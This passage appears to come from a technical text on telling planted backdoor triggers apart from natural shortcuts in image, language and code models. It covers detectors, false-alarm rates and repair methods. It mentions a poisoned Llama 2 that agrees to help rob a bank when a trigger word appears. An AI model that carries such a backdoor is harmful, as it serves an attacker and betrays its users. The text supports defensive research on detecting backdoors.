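Large patches often worked on both clean and backdoored models. Small patches on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time only on some backdoored models, and many of these patches had rediscovered the backdoor. When the sign's class had a planted trigger, 73% of these strong patches sent images to that trigger's target class. Apart from the rediscovered triggers, clean and backdoored models gave similar results. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses are less severe than planted triggers,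 which worked almost every time. Small patches of random noise or pieces of an unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time, so the patch's content mattered too.

Strength alone doesn't distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary strong feature. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural triggers that made a network trained normally on clean data classify every cat image as "bird". An attacker can also use a weaker trigger. In one TrojAI round on language models, four detectors had a perfect AUROC when the triggers were strong. On 12 models with weaker triggers, the worst of the four did little better than guessing.

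A natural weakness need not be an object that anyone can paste. In another TrojAI experiment, a network sorted satellite images into about 60 types of site with 67% accuracy. The researchers compared its error rate p on n images inside some range, such as an hour of the day, with its error rate p′ on n′ images of the same class outside that range:

z = (p − p′) / √[p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

Here p\* is the error rate for both groups combined. For military facilities, z was −14.3 for images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock and −15.5 for a band of longitude that includes much of the Middle East. The researchers tried many ranges (288 for the time of day alone) and kept the most extreme result, which inflates z, but chance would not produce values this large. The method assumes that the attributes are independent. If satellites photograph certain regions at certain hours, the two results may reflect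 a single weakness.

### Natural Trojans in language and code models

TrojAI's chapter on natural Trojans in large language models examines attention in models that researchers had poisoned on purpose. A poisoned Llama 2 refused to help rob a bank, but agreed when the prompt ended with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", and it directed a large share of its attention to that word. The researchers also compared a clean Gemma 2 with two poisoned versions whose triggers were "thick" and "seriously". Each word received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two. This suggests that comparing a model with a clean version can expose a planted word, but each comparison used only five prompts. The study also measured no natural Trojans, so it does not show how a natural trigger would behave.

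Models that process computer code provide better evidence. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched for triggers in models fine-tuned on clean data. When the task was to decide whether a piece of code was defective, renaming a variable to the trigger they found changed the label in 68% of cases for UniXcoder, 38% for CodeBERT and 6% for CodeT5. Planted triggers reached nearly 100% on all three.

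The researchers traced some of these triggers to the training data. They counted a token as biased towards a target if the share of its occurrences with that target was more than three standard deviations above the average for all tokens. Each trigger they examined in two other tasks, code search and code summarization, contained at least one biased token. In the code search trigger "align_FN_loads_sam_filename", for example, "filename" was biased towards searches containing "file". The full trigger raised code to an average position 31% of the way down the search results. Without "filename", the average position was 41%, while removing other tokens generally made little difference.

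Biased tokens used alone worked only slightly better than random ones, so these natural triggers depended on combinations. Therefore, even if a two-by-two test shows that a trigger works through an interaction between features, that doesn't prove the trigger was planted either.

### The argument that a trigger is just another feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nobody can separate triggers from natural features without further assumptions. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then made the trained network more likely to label them "cat". Someone else could have collected the same images without tampering, since cats sometimes wear hats. A method that uses only the dataset must give the same result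 in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", even though no one has tampered with the model. Under most definitions that refer only to a model's behaviour, this would count as a backdoor.

Every defence therefore assumes something about the trigger or the data. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that triggers are small. Khaddaj and colleagues propose instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, and they define strength by how much one more example changes the model. Let g(k) be the average margin by which a model favours the given label on examples with the feature, when k other training examples also have it. The strength is

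s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If the margin rises from 2 to 6 as k goes from 200 to 400, the average strength over that range is 4/200 = 0.02 per example. A common feature such as sky might raise the margin by only 0.4 over the same range, for a strength of 0.002.

To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used the results to estimate how much each training image raised the margin of every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly raised one another's margins, removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in these groups (20% in one case), and trained a new network.

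On eight poisoned datasets, the repair raised accuracy on triggered images from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An existing method did slightly better on six of the datasets, but on the hardest one it reached only 71%, compared with 85% for the repair.

The assumption fails when there are too many poisoned examples. In one dataset, 5% of the images were poisoned, so a random half contained about 1,250 of them. A model trained on that half had already fully learned the backdoor, and one more poisoned image added almost nothing. The estimated strength was close to zero and separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. Training on random 30% samples, with about 750 poisoned images each, raised the AUROC to 0.99. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had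 poisoned, but a tester would have to try several sample sizes without knowing which one worked.

A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so the method will remove clean images if nobody has attacked. Khaddaj and colleagues respond that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to target the planted one instead. That answer is reasonable for someone who wants a safe model, but not for someone who wants to know whether a supplier cheated. The method is also unsuitable for most buyers because it needs the training data and a lot of computation.

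### Comparing a trigger with the difference between two classes

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) checks whether a trigger found by another scanner consists of features that normally separate the two classes. In one example, a clean model had to distinguish two road signs, both blue octagons with different symbols in the middle. The scanner found a small patch that changed the first sign's label to the second's, but the patch resembled the second sign's symbol. A planted trigger is more likely to use features unrelated to either class.

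EX-RAY makes this comparison inside the network. Let v and t be the internal features of an image from the original class and one from the target class. The method searches for the smallest mask M, with values between 0 and 1, that makes both of these swaps work:

- (1 − M) · v + M · t receives the target label.
- (1 − M) · t + M · v receives the original label.

It calculates one mask, A, from ordinary images of the two classes and another, B, from images of the original class with and without the suspected trigger. The overlap is

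overlap = Σ min(Aᵢ, Bᵢ) / min(Σ Aᵢ, Σ Bᵢ)

Suppose A is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If B is (0, 0, 1, 0.2, 0.8), the overlap is 1.8/2 = 0.9, and the trigger is probably natural. If B is (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2), the overlap is 0.2/2 = 0.1, which suggests a planted trigger. Because the search can find different masks for the same features, EX-RAY also classifies a trigger as natural if each mask works in place of the other.

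Liu and colleagues applied this to a scanner called ABS, which they had set to look for large triggers so that it would miss few backdoors. The table shows the results for polygon triggers in three TrojAI rounds.

| Round | Backdoors caught by ABS alone | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged by ABS alone | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 3 | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
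| 4 | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |

Across all the main tests, which included photo filters and ImageNet models, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms and lost up to 30% of the correct detections. On TrojAI's hidden test models, it raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4.

EX-RAY fails when a planted trigger resembles the difference between the classes. In one backdoored model, the trigger was a red polygon and the two signs differed mainly in whether their borders were red or white, so EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural. It can also fail on a clean model whose classes are so alike that almost any disturbance changes the label.

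Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, penalise candidate triggers during the search if their internal features resemble those of clean images from the target class. Without this penalty, strong class features can cause many false alarms. In their tests, Neural Cleanse alone wrongly flagged clean models in 28% of trials on CIFAR-10 and 90% on a set of 40 ImageNet classes. Adding the penalty lowered the ImageNet rate only to 72%. For another detector, MMBD, it lowered the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from 14% to 4%.

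Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat their method with a trigger made from the target class's own features. They blended pieces of a dog's face into other images and labelled those images "dog". MMBD with the penalty still detected the backdoor in at least 90% of trials, so resemblance to the target class doesn't always hide a trigger.

### How many alarms are false?

Some false alarms come from chance. At a 1% false-positive rate, testing all 7,260 pairs of fields in the traffic detector would flag about 73 harmless pairs. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the tester can require a p-value below 0.05/7,260, or about 0.000007, which means the estimated interaction must be at least about 4.5 standard errors from zero. A joint trigger with an interaction of 92 points and a standard error of 3.4 passes, at about 27 standard errors from zero. An interaction of 20 points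 with a standard error of 6.7 fails, at about 3.

Retesting the 73 pairs on fresh inputs would leave fewer than one harmless pair on average, but it removes only pairs that passed by chance. A natural shortcut does change the labels, so it will pass every retest.

When backdoors are rare, most models flagged by a whole-model screen are clean, as calculated earlier. The table shows how much a more accurate test or a second test would help if 100 of 10,000 models had a backdoor and each test caught 95% of those 100.

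| Screen | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test with 5% false alarms | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| One test with 1% false alarms | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Two independent tests, each with 5% false alarms | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Two tests that share half of their false alarms | 90 | 260 | 26% |

In the last row, half of the 495 clean models have a natural shortcut that sets off both tests, so the second test adds much less than you would expect from its error rate. This is a realistic concern because at least half of the TrojAI teams misjudged the same 7% of clean models.

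By the same calculation, if one model in 100 had a backdoor, only 2% of the models ABS flagged at its round 2 rates would be backdoored. Adding EX-RAY would raise this to 17%, a large improvement, but still too low to justify accusing anyone of planting a backdoor.

### Reference models and a second test

Comparison with clean models can lower the false alarm rate because it shows which effects are normal. In the weight-based search for triggers described earlier, Khilar found that two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same original ranked tokens in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.78. The raw ranking therefore reflected mainly the original model. Khilar's method instead calculates how far each token's score lies from the average for clean models:

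z = (score in the suspect model − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

The clean models have to be comparable to the suspect model. When their training settings differed from the suspect's, the detector flagged two of six clean models. It flagged none after the weight changes were rescaled to a common size, but with only six models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

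The same idea applies to flip rates. If inserting a feature changes 60% of labels in the suspect model and between 2% and 8% in comparable clean ones, ordinary training is an unlikely explanation. If all the models respond equally, the feature is probably a shortcut they share. With 19 clean models, an untampered suspect would have the highest flip rate one time in 20 by chance, so a handful of clean models can't support a very low false-positive rate.

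Reference models are better for detecting tampering if they were trained on independently collected data. Chen, Sun and colleagues found that natural triggers often carried over to other models trained on the same dataset, but a planted trigger would carry over too if that dataset were poisoned. Using independently collected data may produce new false alarms, however, because the datasets differ.

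A second test helps most when it relies on different evidence from the first. For example, inserting Khilar's candidate tokens into prompts rules out many chance patterns in the weights, but a natural trigger could pass both tests. Checking the labels of training examples that contain the feature gives evidence about where it came from.

### Does it matter who caused it?

A harmful shortcut needs fixing whatever its cause. If a classifier fails to recognize a military base when the image includes a soccer field, the owner has the same problem whether an attacker planted the association or the training data had too many photographs of schools. Outsiders may even find a natural weakness more easily than a planted one, because they can look for it in public data or in other models trained on that data.

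Natural and planted triggers can also be repaired in similar ways. Chen, Sun and colleagues trained UniXcoder to ignore the natural triggers they had found, which reduced the triggers' success rate from 68% to 1.2% without lowering accuracy. The same training lowered the rate in CodeT5 only from 6.4% to 5.7%. In a small experiment by Liu and colleagues, natural triggers were harder to remove than planted ones. After the same amount of retraining, the smallest patch that still worked grew from 26 to 60 pixels on average for natural triggers and from 19 to 97 for planted ones. Repairing natural triggers also reduced accuracy more (2.8 points compared with 1.0), probably because these triggers overlap with features that the network needs.

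Intent still affects what the owner should do next. Someone who planted one trigger may have planted others and may have tampered with other models from the same supplier, so replacing the model could be safer than repairing it. If the feature is a natural shortcut, the owner needs more varied data, such as cows on beaches and military bases with soccer fields. To accuse a supplier, the owner needs evidence of how the feature got there. A group of malicious records in the traffic data that all had a time to live of 66 and the label "benign" would be strong evidence of tampering, but correctly labelled photographs of cats in hats would not.
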